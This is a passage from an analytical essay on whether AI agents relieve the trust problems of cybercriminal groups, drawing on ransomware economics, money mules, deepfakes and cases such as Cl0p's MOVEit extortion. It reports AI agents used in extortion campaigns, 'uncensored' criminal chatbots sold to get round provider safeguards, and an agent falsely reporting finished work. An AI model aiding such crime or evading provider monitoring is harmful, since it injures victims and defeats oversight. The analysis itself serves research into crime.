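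Their main evidence is the history of ransomware, which grew rapidly in the late 2010s using technology that criminals had used in banking malware for nearly a decade. Groups switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations that could pay more, and had people direct each attack and adapt it to the victim. They specialised, organised themselves more like businesses and built recognisable brands. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to collect payment.

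They therefore argue that a model that finds many more security flaws would not cause a large rise in ransomware, because access to victims does not limit the business. When the group Cl0p gained data on more than a thousand victims at once, it seems to have struggled to deal with them all. Cheaper access might then mostly move money from access brokers to affiliates, without causing many more attacks.

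Ransomware grew partly because specialisation and better management let more people work together productively. This suggests that a tool that replaces some of those people could matter more than one that finds new victims. Cryptocurrency also suggests that new technology can have a significant effect on crime, since it removed a serious obstacle to getting paid.

Their argument also applies better to established groups than to the capable people without connections whom distrust has probably kept out. A successful gang that changes its methods risks a steady income, which these newcomers don't have. They could therefore be among the first to depend on agents, even if established groups carried on as before.

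The security company Trend Micro makes a much more dramatic forecast. SecurityBrief UK's *Agentic AI set to turbocharge cybercrime automation* (2025) summarises it as a shift from cybercrime-as-a-service to "cybercrime-as-a-servant", in which criminals use agents instead of human subcontractors. One program would assign jobs to specialised agents and monitor their work, and ransomware groups would need fewer skilled affiliates. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in this forecast, and its own account ends by recommending its products. Its researchers built a system that sorted stolen data and wrote extortion emails, a job that had taken people weeks. This shows that the work can be automated in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that criminals will reorganise around it.

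Hilt and McArdle, who wrote Trend Micro's account, agree with Lyne and MacColl that criminals will adopt new technology rapidly when their existing schemes earn less, and that most are still only experimenting with AI. But Lyne and MacColl regard ransomware as profitable enough to discourage change, while Hilt and McArdle think its success rate is already falling because victims defend themselves better. Reliable figures on ransom income and costs would help settle this disagreement, but counts of attacks would not, since a group may attack more often because fewer victims pay.

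McArdle returned to the subject at a conference in Dublin in November 2026, where he said ransomware had been "pretty stagnant and boring" for the past couple of years (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). Groups had used AI to work faster, but they still bought access from brokers and extorted victims in the same way. He expected this to change in 2027, when access brokers would lose business and more ransomware groups would form.

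McArdle also predicted that large groups would take over smaller ones for their technology "or even just their affiliate networks". This fits poorly with the earlier forecast that agents would reduce the need for skilled affiliates, since a large group would have little reason to take over a rival for its affiliates if software could replace them cheaply. Perhaps McArdle expects agents to replace only mediocre affiliates, but then groups would still have the problem of finding and keeping good ones.

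### How rare attacks and a slow market fit together

Anthropic describes the same period very differently from Hughes and colleagues. In its September 2026 report, the company argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It reports that a lone activist, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. It adds that investigators can no longer infer who was behind an attack from its sophistication.

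That claim is about what some individuals can now do, while the forum research is about what most people in a particular community actually do, so both can be correct. Anthropic looked for the most notable misuse of its models, so finding agents in use among every type of attacker it investigated is weak evidence of how common they are. Its separate study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity is broader, but covers only some of the company's bans.

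Random samples of forum posts also tend to miss rare events. Suppose one thread in 2,000 described an advanced operation run with agents. About 49 of the 97,895 threads would then describe one, but a random sample of 300 would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. The researchers' targeted search improved the odds, but only if the operators talked openly about what they were doing.

A few operators can still cause a large share of the harm. The criminal in Anthropic's first extortion case may have attacked 17 organisations in a month. Fifty people working at that rate would be hard to notice among the thousands of members of a large forum, but they would attack 10,200 organisations in a year, more than twice the 4,873 ransomware attacks that Symantec counted in 2024.

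This calculation also implies a limit on the number of such operators. A sustained rise of that size would be hard to miss, even if public counts leave out victims who pay quietly. Either there are far fewer than 50 operators at that level, or they work in short bursts, or most of their victims never appear in the statistics.

### How to tell a delay from lasting resistance

The market may have changed little because criminals need time to learn how to use agents, or because agents don't solve the problems most of them have. Dupont and colleagues use a standard theory of how innovations spread, in which the first 2.5% of people experiment, another 13.5% follow early, and the majority wait to see results. Adoption looks almost flat at first, so a single survey cannot distinguish an innovation that will spread from one that will stay with a few enthusiasts.

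Job advertisements on criminal forums would be more informative if researchers tracked them over time. They could compare advertisements for work that agents do fairly well, such as coding, with those for work that agents have not been shown to do, such as laundering money. If agents are replacing people, advertisements for the first kind of work should fall relative to the second. A drop in both might only mean that criminals had moved from forums to private chats.

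Improvements in AI models offer another test of what holds novice criminals back. If the obstacle is guardrails, their results should improve noticeably once they can download an open-weight model that is good enough for the job. A better model should make little difference if they lack customers, contacts or a workable scheme. Interviews with people who tried agents and gave up would help explain why they stopped.

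Court records and leaked chats could show what happens in groups that avoid forums. Researchers could compare how many people it took to attack a given number of victims before and after capable agents became available. They would also need to know whether the organisers of any smaller groups had tried to find partners first.

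## Whether AI removes the trust problem or moves it

An affiliate who replaces a coder with an agent no longer has to worry that the coder will leak the source code or talk to the police. The fourth step of the argument is that nothing equally risky takes the coder's place. But even a very capable agent could be just as risky, because somebody has to supply it and the affiliate has to rely on what it produces.

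### The case that the problem disappears

People cheat their partners for money, and one huge ransom can end years of cooperation. An AI agent gets no share of the ransom and has no use for one, so as far as greed is concerned, an operator can rely on it as much for a $10 million job as for a $10,000 one.

Police also can't arrest an agent and offer it a lighter sentence for naming its operator. An agent's competence is easier to judge than a stranger's. A coder on a forum may have only a nickname and a few reviews, while millions of people use the leading models and some publish tests of what they can do.

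Drug traffickers have already tried doing without people for similar reasons. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence* (Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a semi-submersible boat, able to carry 1.5 tons of cocaine, that the Colombian navy seized in July 2025. The boat was remote-controlled, so it is only a parallel to an AI agent, but it had no crew for police to turn against the traffickers. Pilots had also become difficult to recruit for such dangerous journeys.

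Tom Davidson and colleagues make a more general form of this argument in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They argue that people who wanted to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. If AI systems did that work, a coup would need the consent of far fewer people. Criminals have to worry about refusal too. Conti's managers gave recruits evasive answers about who employed them, presumably because some would have left if they had known.

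Davidson and colleagues worry most about heads of state and leaders of AI companies, who might be able to make a powerful model obey them. A ransomware affiliate is only a customer of the company running the model, and that company wants to stop the attack. Even coup plotters could not be sure an AI system would obey them, since whoever built it might have given it a secret loyalty to somebody else.

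### What the operator relies on instead

An agent with no motive to cheat can still fail its operator. The agent in the Chinese espionage campaign reported passwords that did not work, and JadePuffer's first agent threw away the key victims would have needed. A mistaken report that the work is finished can do as much damage as a lie told out of greed. An operator who can code may notice the problem, but one who uses an agent because they can't code may learn of it only when a victim pays and the files stay locked.

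The usual remedies against a bad partner do not work on an AI agent. An operator cannot fine it, reveal its secrets or ruin its name on a forum. The operator can switch to another model, but that does not recover what the first one lost.

Most agents also involve a third party, the model's provider, which can close a customer's account in the middle of an attack and report what it has recorded. How often this happens depends on how well providers detect misuse. Hughes and colleagues describe chatbots as a control point from which police could watch what users do.

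An AI provider is in one respect more dangerous to a criminal group than an accomplice is, because it has less to lose by informing. A coder who informs on a gang has usually committed crimes that the gang can reveal in return, and the gang may also be able to take revenge. A provider that reports a customer loses only a subscription, and the customer has no comparable hold over it.

AI providers can also stop an operation without identifying anybody. Some malware gets new code from a commercial model while it is running. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that such malware will become common, partly because the provider can disable it by cancelling its access key. By contrast, when a human coder quits, the group still has the programs that coder wrote.

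The agent's own records, such as the reports that Northwave's investigators found on an attacker's machine, can also expose the group. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that researchers see basic mistakes in many early AI-assisted attacks, including exposed servers and prompts left behind in malware. If police seize a readable log, they can use it without the cooperation of an arrested accomplice, who may stay silent or demand a deal.

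With an open-weight model, the operator no longer depends on an AI provider, but somebody has to set the model up and run it. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required significant technical expertise and computing resources. The people with the least skill have the most to gain from an agent that does a specialist's work, but they are also the most likely to depend on somebody else to provide it.

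### Sellers of AI access who cheat

Some criminals buy access to AI from resellers, so they are again dealing with strangers in a market. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot platforms. From January 2026 they also saw a notable increase in obvious scams, mostly by people who pretended to resell access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive plans. Darkode's members complained most about this same kind of fraud. Hughes and colleagues do not say how many buyers lost money.

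Other sellers deliver a product but lie about what it is. WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, appeared in March 2023, and Ciancaglini and Sancho found many later services that used its name but almost certainly had no connection to the original. Criminal brands have no trademark protection, so a good reputation attracts impostors as well as customers. One website asked for investment in a new "unconstrained" model and claimed that 147 investors had already put in more than $3 million, a figure the researchers doubt.

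Xanthorox, a service that charged $300 a month, claimed to run an uncensored model on its own computers. Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong evidence that it was secretly passing requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. Customers may have believed that no AI company could see their requests, but if the researchers are right, they were relying on a large AI company as well as the seller. Xanthorox's operator had reportedly come out of a failed partnership with another group trading on the WormGPT name, so people who sell AI tools to replace human partners can still have trouble with partners of their own.

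The best measurements of this kind of cheating come from outside crime. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Most of the buyers were researchers in places such as China, where they could not easily buy access to some leading models. Fifteen of the resellers were individuals who did not properly disclose who they were, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study was written.

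Zhang and colleagues tested three popular resellers by sending prompts to 24 of the models they offered and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this identity check, and another three differed substantially from the official version. One Google model scored about 84% on a set of medical questions when the researchers bought access from Google and about 37% through the resellers. The identity check is probabilistic, so a failure suggests but does not prove that the seller substituted another model.

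These buyers faced both hidden information and hidden action, as criminals do with human partners. A seller who passed the check one day could switch to a cheaper model the next. Zhang and colleagues note that independent services for testing resellers have begun to appear, much as criminal forums developed reviewers for stolen data.

It is unclear how far the figures apply to criminals. A researcher may not notice a weaker model for months, while a criminal operator would soon notice that an AI agent could not get anything done. But criminals have even fewer ways than researchers to get their money back. They also have to consider that the police might be running the service, as when an FBI agent helped run DarkMarket.

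### The chain with an agent in it

The chain formula from earlier allows a rough comparison of these risks. If eight partners are each 95% likely to stay loyal, the chance that none of them betrays the group is 66%. If an agent replaces five of them and never causes trouble, the chance rises to 86%. But if there is a 25% chance that the agent ruins the operation or exposes the operator, the chance of success is 0.86 × 0.75, or 64%, slightly lower than with all eight partners.

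The agent's 25% risk is only an illustration, as nobody has measured it. If each of the five people it replaces has an independent 5% chance of betraying the group, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The agent makes the operation safer only if its risk is lower than that.

The result changes if the partners are less reliable. With five partners who are each 80% likely to stay loyal, the chance that at least one betrays the group is 67%, so even a poor agent would be an improvement.

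| Team | Partners 95% loyal | Partners 80% loyal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight partners | 66% | 17% |
| Three partners and a perfect agent | 86% | 51% |
| Three partners and an agent with a 25% risk | 64% | 38% |
| Three partners and five agents, each with a separate 25% risk | 20% | 12% |

The last row assumes that each of the five jobs can go wrong independently. This might be right for technical mistakes, since an agent that negotiates well can still write bad ransomware. It's less plausible for exposure, because one company may see all five jobs and close one account. Counting the agent as a single link when it does five separate jobs could make it look much safer than it is.

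It also matters whether the agent just fails or exposes its operator, since an operator can often repeat a failed task. Suppose the agent's 25% failure rate is made up of 20 points of harmless failures and 5 points of exposure, and the operator keeps trying until the agent either works or exposes them. The agent then works 94% of the time, and the whole operation succeeds 80% of the time. If 5 points are harmless and 20 are exposure, the operation succeeds only 68% of the time. Better models should fail less often, but they will not necessarily reduce exposure, which depends more on providers and police.

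An operator might choose the agent even if it doesn't make success more likely. Suppose each human partner takes 10% of the ransom, as Karakurt's negotiator did. With eight partners, the operator keeps 20% and, given a 66% chance of success, can expect about 13% of the ransom. With three partners and the risky agent, the operator keeps 70% and can expect about 45%. So criminals could adopt agents widely just because agents are cheap, and that would not show that the trust problem had gone away.

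### AI as translator, recruiter and manager

AI can also make it easier to work with people. The best-documented use is translation. The security company Rapid7 says that criminals now use AI to speed up routine jobs such as translating messages to victims, sorting stolen data and forging documents, and that some of these tasks once required outside support. A gang that used to pay a translator may no longer need one.

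A translator can become powerful within a group. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, gives the example of Aman Abdurrahman, who translated Islamic State texts from Arabic into Indonesian while in prison. The translations established him as an ideologue and helped bring many Indonesians into the group he led. In August 2023, a media outlet linked to Islamic State appears to have used AI to transcribe and translate the announcement of a new leader. Extremists and fraudsters have different aims, but AI translation could let the leaders of either reach people without an intermediary who might become powerful.

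Translation between criminal partners could matter more than translation between criminals and their victims. Hughes and colleagues point out that shared languages largely determine who trades with whom in cybercrime, and suggest that better translation might make the markets more international. A Brazilian fraudster could then hire a Russian coder without speaking Russian. This is still conjecture, and better translation would help criminals find partners much more than it would help them trust those partners. The fraudster would have more candidates but know less about each, and would find it harder to threaten somebody so far away.

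Claims about recruitment have even less evidence behind them. Velasco and colleagues say in their introduction that criminals can use AI to improve their recruitment of young offenders. But their section on recruitment describes recruiters who attract teenagers with social media, slang, emojis and games, and it gives no example of recruiters using AI. The problem is serious enough that eight countries set up a task force with Europol in April 2025 to tackle the hiring of young people for violence. Criminal networks also use young people as money mules, partly to keep their own members away from the police.

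RSIS similarly found no evidence that organised groups were using chatbots to radicalise people. It warns that agents might one day find vulnerable people, contact them through invented personas and talk to each one at length. A human recruiter can do this with only a few people at a time. The dating-app studio showed that AI personas can keep thousands of conversations going. But its users expected strangers to write to them, so persuading somebody to open a bank account for a criminal may be harder.

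An AI recruiter could make each recruit less of a risk to the group, even if it did not find better people. A money mule who has only dealt with a chatbot cannot identify the person behind it, so a group might add many mules with little extra danger that one of them would wreck the operation. But the chatbot's provider might see all of those conversations.

The idea of AI as a broker is also mostly speculative. Hilt and McArdle compare today's cybercrime to ordering from a menu, where the criminal has to buy each part from a different seller and put the parts together. They think agents could upend this arrangement. A broker would certainly have work to do. Sundriyal and colleagues studied nine communities on the dark-web forum Dread and found that those for forged identities, attacks on banks and laundering had few members in common. Only five of 50,761 users had posted in all nine. An agent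 could search all nine in an afternoon, but it could not vouch for anybody it found, and a good broker is valuable partly for knowing who can be relied on.

Adopting AI can even add a human broker. *Use of Artificial Intelligence by High Risk Criminal Networks* (Aguilar Antonio, 2025) states that Mexican cartels have kept their hierarchies but depend on technology brokers to supply AI tools. If so, a cartel has gained a supplier who knows its plans. The support for this claim is thin, however, because the paper's only source for it is a general Europol report on criminal networks.

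There is some evidence that criminal groups use AI in day-to-day management. The dating-app studio had a model suggest replies for its workers to send, which probably let less experienced people do the job. There is no comparable evidence of a criminal group using AI to vet its partners. An agent could check years of a seller's posts for contradictions, but it would not find a secret arrangement with the police or predict that a loyal partner would later receive a better offer.

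### Reputations that anybody can generate

AI can also make vetting harder by making it easier to look trustworthy. Helpful, knowledgeable posts used to be fairly convincing signals in Gambetta's sense, because writing them took time and expertise that many impostors lacked.

Suppose a swindler needs 200 such posts to win a buyer's confidence and then steals $300, the median loss in the Darkode disputes. At 15 minutes a post, building the reputation takes 50 hours, so the fraud earns $6 an hour. If AI cuts the time to one minute a post, the fraud earns $90 an hour. The numbers are invented apart from the $300, but they illustrate how AI can make a fraud more attractive without increasing the amount stolen.

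Hughes and colleagues found forum members using AI to write low-quality posts to improve their standing, often long lists explaining basic security concepts. Several forums were struggling with waves of these posts. One member complained about someone who had changed their username and tone and was using AI to pose as a cryptocurrency expert.

The complaint also shows that the trick failed with at least that reader. Members of coding forums claim to recognise AI-written programs by their style, though nobody has tested how often they are right. The evidence so far shows that generated posts annoy people and waste their time. Hughes and colleagues report no deals that went wrong because a buyer believed in a generated reputation, but both members and researchers would find it hard to spot a successful fake.

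Faked faces are a similar problem. Velasco and colleagues describe Haotian AI, a program priced at $1,200 to $9,900 that changes a person's face and voice during a live call. Its documented customers are scammers who want to deceive victims. If criminals began to suspect each other of using it, they could no longer rely on a video call as a middle step between trusting a nickname and meeting in person. An undercover officer could presumably use such a program too.

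AI could help affiliates vet candidates but also make the signals they rely on less reliable, and these effects could roughly cancel out. If fake profiles double the number of unsuitable candidates, the share of suitable coders in the earlier example falls from one in ten to one in 19. Even if AI also halves the work of vetting each candidate, finding a suitable coder takes the affiliate almost as much work as before.

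Some signs of trustworthiness are much harder to fake with AI. A buyer can test a sample of stolen data, escrow requires real money, a friend who recommends someone risks their own reputation, and a former classmate has known the offender for years. If posts and video calls become less convincing, criminals will probably rely more on these older signals, most of which favour people who already have contacts.

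### One-person gangs or larger groups

AI could make some criminal groups smaller and others larger, because it changes how much each additional person contributes. A partner who is 95% likely to stay loyal is worth the risk only if they raise the group's takings by more than about 5%. A coder who would once have raised takings by 40% may add only 3% to a group with a good coding agent, so the group does without one. A launderer in another country who was useless to the same group because nobody could talk to him may add 20% once AI can translate, which gives the group a reason to bring him in.

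The lone activist in Anthropic's report used agents to do a team's technical work. Axios reports that in a case investigated by the security company Sygnia, a lone hacker used AI to carry out an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. Both cases show how much labour an agent can save, but not how many people the operator would otherwise have recruited.

Other operators kept working with people. The ShinyHunters affiliates remained part of a collective even though agents did nearly all the work in their largest operation, and the dating-app studio hired people for video calls. Some offenders may also dislike working alone. Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to hacking forums valued the company as much as the knowledge, and many disliked the idea of talking to a chatbot instead.

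In the table for the chain calculation, using the agent with a 25% risk slightly reduces the chance of success for a team of 95% loyal partners but more than doubles it for a team of 80% loyal ones. Organisers would therefore probably replace strangers they hired on a forum sooner than friends they have known for years. That would lead more often to small groups of people who trust each other and use agents for work they used to buy from outsiders than to criminals working alone.

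An organiser without connections would still be at a disadvantage. With the same agent and three remaining partners, an organiser whose partners are 95% loyal has a 64% chance of success, while one whose partners are strangers who are 80% loyal has a 38% chance. The agent narrows the gap, since the chances were 66% and 17% when both organisers needed eight partners. The gap closes completely only if the agent can also do the last three jobs.

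## The human roles that remain

Much of the work that agents leave to people depends on what a person has rather than on skill. Criminal groups hire money mules, for example, for their bank accounts. An agent can write code, but it has no legal identity, government post, body or past dealings with victims. The people who supply these things often have little skill, so better technical tools do not remove the need for them.

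### Money mules and cash-out

Much of the best evidence on cash-out comes from the Netherlands. *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, a 2019 review by Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, covers research on how profit-driven cybercriminals cooperate and handle money. It draws on their own study of 30 Dutch cases of cybercrime and traditional organised crime, and on investigations in several other countries. They call the practical problems that any criminal business has to solve "logistical bottlenecks". This term is broader than "coordination bottleneck", since some of these problems don't involve a partner. One major logistical bottleneck is spending the money without attracting the authorities' attention.

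Many of the networks in this research had three layers. Core members, who often knew each other offline, planned the crimes. Facilitators supplied services such as malware, and money mules were at the bottom. In phishing and banking fraud, stolen money went first to a mule's account, and the mule withdrew it as cash. Banks compare payments with a customer's usual behaviour and stop odd transfers abroad, so groups needed mules in the same country as their victims. Mules were mostly aged 18 to 22 and came from disadvantaged areas of big cities.

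Some core members met and hired their technical specialists online, but still used offline contacts to find mules. If an agent replaced the malware developer, these groups would still have to recruit mules, which is the recruitment that depends most on local contacts. If the agent also helped them steal more, they would need more mules.

A recent Spanish case gives an idea of how many mules a large fraud network uses. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) describes a network with at least 800 bank accounts, 120 business accounts and 67 outside accomplices who acted as mules. Investigators confirmed that €94 million had passed through the network, or about €1.4 million per mule. The cash-out exposed the network, because the investigation began when police noticed signs of money laundering at 19 companies.

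Cryptocurrency has not removed the problem of cashing out either. Leukfeldt and colleagues found that cybercriminals, like traditional offenders, preferred cash and usually converted at least part of their digital income. Large exchanges often ask for identification, so some offenders paid relatively high commissions to private exchangers who did not. The researchers think this conversion is probably one of the most important bottlenecks because it often leaves a trace.

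The evidence that many groups used money mules and cash is firm, but the evidence that they had to is weaker. Police can easily find mules because their names are on the accounts, while a group that manages without them may never appear in a police file. The research was also done before 2020, when fewer businesses accepted cryptocurrency.

### Identities that pass checks

A convincing false identity could replace a willing mule. Leukfeldt and colleagues mention offenders who opened payment service accounts with someone else's personal details. Since then, AI has made it easier to forge documents and to change how a person's face looks on a live video call.

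*Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Janus, 2026) describes how an employee of a company in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfake versions of colleagues. Staff at the advertising company WPP saw through a similar call from a fake chief executive. Janus, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, argues that sophisticated campaigns are becoming accessible to almost anyone, with "no skills required, just foul intentions".

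Her examples concern companies, relatives and romantic partners, and none involves an identity check at a bank. A fake colleague has to convince one employee for the length of a call, while a fake customer has to pass a check designed to catch impostors, and the account then has to look normal for as long as the group uses it. The Hong Kong fraudsters also needed somewhere to receive $25 million, which the deepfake did not provide.

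Identity checks have never kept out every criminal. Conti, for example, had money at two exchanges that check their customers' identities. Software may well take over more of this role than of the others, but there is little evidence either way. Figures on how many fake customers banks accept, and how long their accounts last, would be much more useful than further examples of deepfake scams.

### Officials and bank employees

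Lusthaus (2025) includes protectors among the people in the cybercrime industry. A corrupt police officer can warn a gang about a raid or let a case drop, but only because of the job. An agent might write a persuasive bribe offer, but an official still has to accept it.

The evidence that cybercriminals depend on such people is weak. Leukfeldt and colleagues describe research in which respondents said that corrupt officials in Eastern Europe or Russia had to be involved in some cases. The researchers found no evidence of this in the criminal investigations they analysed, but Dutch police files are unlikely to record bribes paid in Russia, so this does not settle the matter.

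Many offenders may not need a personal protector. If a government ignores attacks on foreigners, every offender who lives there is protected, including those with no connections.

There is better evidence for corrupt bank employees. Some told criminals which accounts were worth robbing. Others raised the withdrawal limits on mules' accounts, so the group needed fewer mules. An agent that sorts stolen data might do some of the work of choosing accounts. Raising limits requires access to the bank's systems, and getting that access without an employee would be much harder than phishing.

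### A name that victims believe

A victim who pays to keep stolen data private is relying on the group's promise not to release it, and an AI agent cannot give an unknown group a record of keeping such promises. According to RUSI's analysis, ransomware groups built brands partly so that victims would trust them in negotiations.

That trust has proved misplaced. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, says LockBit kept data it had promised to delete, which police discovered when they took down its systems in February 2024. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) also describes a June 2026 attack on the software company Klue. After somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of it. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients paid in cases of pure data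 theft, a record low.

Somebody leaked the internal chats of the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data from law firms. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents secret. The group may have intended to keep its promise, but victims were also relying on everyone with access to its chats not to leak them.

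A famous name may therefore be worth less than it used to be. Attackers with no group behind them, whom Coveware calls lone wolves, were the largest category in its cases in the second quarter of 2026, at 17%. Their share fell to 6% in the third quarter, which still tied them with the largest group. People do attack without a brand, but these figures count attacks rather than payments, and lone wolves may earn much less per victim.

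Encryption makes reputation less important, because a victim can ask for proof that the key works. An agent that writes reliable ransomware could therefore partly make up for an operator's lack of reputation. Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption because payments for silence have become so uncertain. Its figures come only from its own clients, who have professional advice and may refuse to pay more often than other victims.

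### Bottlenecks and saturation

A shortage of launderers and a shortage of victims willing to pay both limit a criminal business, but only the first gets better with more staff. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, offer a way to keep such limits apart. They treat each type of cybercrime as a start-up and examine it in six stages. Applied to ransomware, the account goes roughly like this:

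1. **Infrastructure that lets the crime start.** Cryptocurrency gave attackers a practical way to collect ransoms.
2. **Barriers to entry.** A new group needs working ransomware and access to victims.
3. **Ways to scale.** Groups let affiliates use their tools and so attack many companies at once.
4. **Bottlenecks that inhibit scaling.** Negotiators, launderers and managers can each handle only so much work.
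5. **Reasons defenders are ineffective.** Many attackers live where the victims' police cannot arrest them.
6. **Eventual limits to growth.** The market reaches saturation when further attacks bring in little extra money.

Agents can lower some barriers to entry and relieve technical bottlenecks. They do much less to prevent saturation, and could cause it sooner by helping more groups compete for the same ransoms.

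The researchers also explain on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. They compare this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Agents could therefore matter most before a group has earned anything, when it could not afford a payroll like Conti's. The framework is based on experience and case studies, so it is more useful for sorting explanations than for showing which limit matters most.

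Recent figures look a little like saturation. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites estimates by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that ransomware payments fell by 8% in 2025, to about $820 million, while claimed attacks rose by about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%. Attackers make these claims themselves and sometimes lie, so the true fall could be smaller.

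The number of attackers has still kept growing. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. The ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity, according to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026). If agents helped the new attackers get started, those attackers have mostly entered a market where each attack earns less.

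### Cl0p's thousand victims

The ransomware group Cl0p reached its limits after a successful break-in. In May 2023 it used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from a very large number of organisations. It encrypted nothing, so it had to make money by persuading victims to pay it not to publish their data.

Extortionists normally contact their victims, but Cl0p posted a notice telling victims to contact it within about a week. ITPro's *MOVEit cyber attack* reports speculation that the group had taken too much data to work out whose it was. Mike Stokkel, an analyst at the security company Fox-IT, told TechTarget that going through petabytes of data and negotiating would take time.

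In Computer Weekly's *One month after MOVEit*, Charles Carmakal of the security company Mandiant, who worked with many of the victims, said that Cl0p was a small team whose members had "overwhelmed themselves" and were making mistakes. Christopher Budd of Sophos compared the group to a helpdesk that gets swamped over the holidays. Both were judging from outside, and although Cl0p's behaviour fits their explanation, a group might also ask victims to get in touch simply because it is less work than contacting them.

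Coveware's estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) point to another problem. The paper compares Cl0p's campaigns, each of which exploited a different program. The last column multiplies the estimates in the two columns before it.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
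| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | Unknown |

From Cl0p's GoAnywhere campaign to its MOVEit campaign, the number of victims rose about 20-fold, but the number who paid rose only about 2.5-fold. Cl0p's workload does not seem to be the only reason, because the share that paid did not recover in the much smaller Cleo campaign, in which Coveware saw nobody pay. Coveware puts more weight on victims' choices. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Yet few victims even engaged with Cl0p after its 2025 campaign against an Oracle business program, even though the data was sensitive and victims often could not tell what had been taken.

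The MOVEit campaign may still have been very profitable. CRN's *MOVEit Attacks Could Yield Up To $100M In Extortion Payments* reported in 2023 that Cl0p had sharply raised its demands and that the few victims who paid were paying far more than usual. If 50 to 75 victims paid a total of $100 million, each would have paid $1.3 million to $2 million on average.

Agents could have helped with Cl0p's workload. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations used an agent to sort stolen data and write individual demands. Translation would also have helped Cl0p, whose members did not speak English as their first language. An agent could do much less about victims who had decided that paying was pointless. The case therefore shows a limit on what the group could do after the break-in, but only part of that limit would take a human to overcome.

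### Why the unchanged work sets the pace

Speeding up most of a job has less effect than one might expect if the rest takes as long as before. Suppose an extortion scheme takes 100 hours of work. Agents make 70% of it ten times faster, and the other 30%, such as moving money and dealing with people, does not change. The total is now:

70/10 + 30 = 37 hours

The whole scheme is about 2.7 times faster (100/37). Even if the agents did their part instantly, the 30 hours of human work would limit the speedup to about 3.3 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Human work used to take up 30% of the time and now takes up 81%, so further improvements in hacking would make little difference.

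A group can get past this limit by adding people. Attacking ten times as many victims in the same period takes ten times as many hours of human work, and probably more mules and launderers. Agents could therefore increase the number of partners a successful operator has to find, even while reducing the number needed for each attack.

Nobody has measured how work is divided in a real group, so the 70% figure is only an illustration. The formula also treats all human work alike. Sixty-seven mules are easier to find than 67 good negotiators, and a task that takes an hour can still stop the operation if nobody will do it.

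### Automation, cryptocurrency and hired strangers

The 30% could also shrink. If half of it became ten times faster too, the whole scheme would be about 4.3 times faster than at the start, instead of 2.7. Negotiation is an obvious candidate because agents already write ransom demands and hold long conversations with romance scam victims.

Cryptocurrency has already replaced some people. A ransomware group can receive millions of dollars without money mules, while a group that robs bank accounts may need dozens. It can also pay its staff in cryptocurrency, as Conti did, and leave them to convert their own wages. As more businesses accept cryptocurrency, offenders may have less reason to want cash.

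But working alone makes one part of cash-out harder, because the operator has to convert money that partners would have converted themselves. In the earlier example, replacing five of eight partners with agents raised the operator's share of the ransom from 20% to 70%, so the operator has three and a half times as much to convert. Leukfeldt and colleagues note that anonymity may be harder to keep with larger amounts of bitcoin.

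The use of hired strangers is the most serious objection, because a group does not need to trust someone who knows almost nothing. In October 2026 Latvian police detained a courier born in 1959, who they said had collected cash from fraud victims for an organised group. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) reports that he received his instructions by phone or messaging app. He said he had taken a job with a foreign company and had never met his employer. The fraud had attracted investors with AI-generated videos of public officials, but it used a person to collect the money.

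An agent could plausibly send such instructions, and might even recruit the courier. Leukfeldt and colleagues describe technical experts who also did not need to know what buyers would do with the IT tools they sold or modified.

A courier who knows nothing can reveal little, but he still has the cash. He can steal it, or go to the police when he realises what the job is, and the group has no guilty secret to hold over him. He also has to deliver the money to somebody. The Latvian courier took it to addresses that a group member had given him. He was a suspect when he described what he knew, and others in his position may understand more than they admit.

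Using strangers therefore reduces how much a group has to trust each person, but not how many people it needs. An operator who relies on them has to keep replacing those who steal, quit or go to prison. Latvian police arrested 11 suspected mules and couriers in that one month. Replacing recruits is a smaller obstacle than finding a first-rate coder who will not leak the source code, and it would probably not stop a determined organiser, but it would make the operation more expensive and leave more traces.

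### Groups that move goods or use violence

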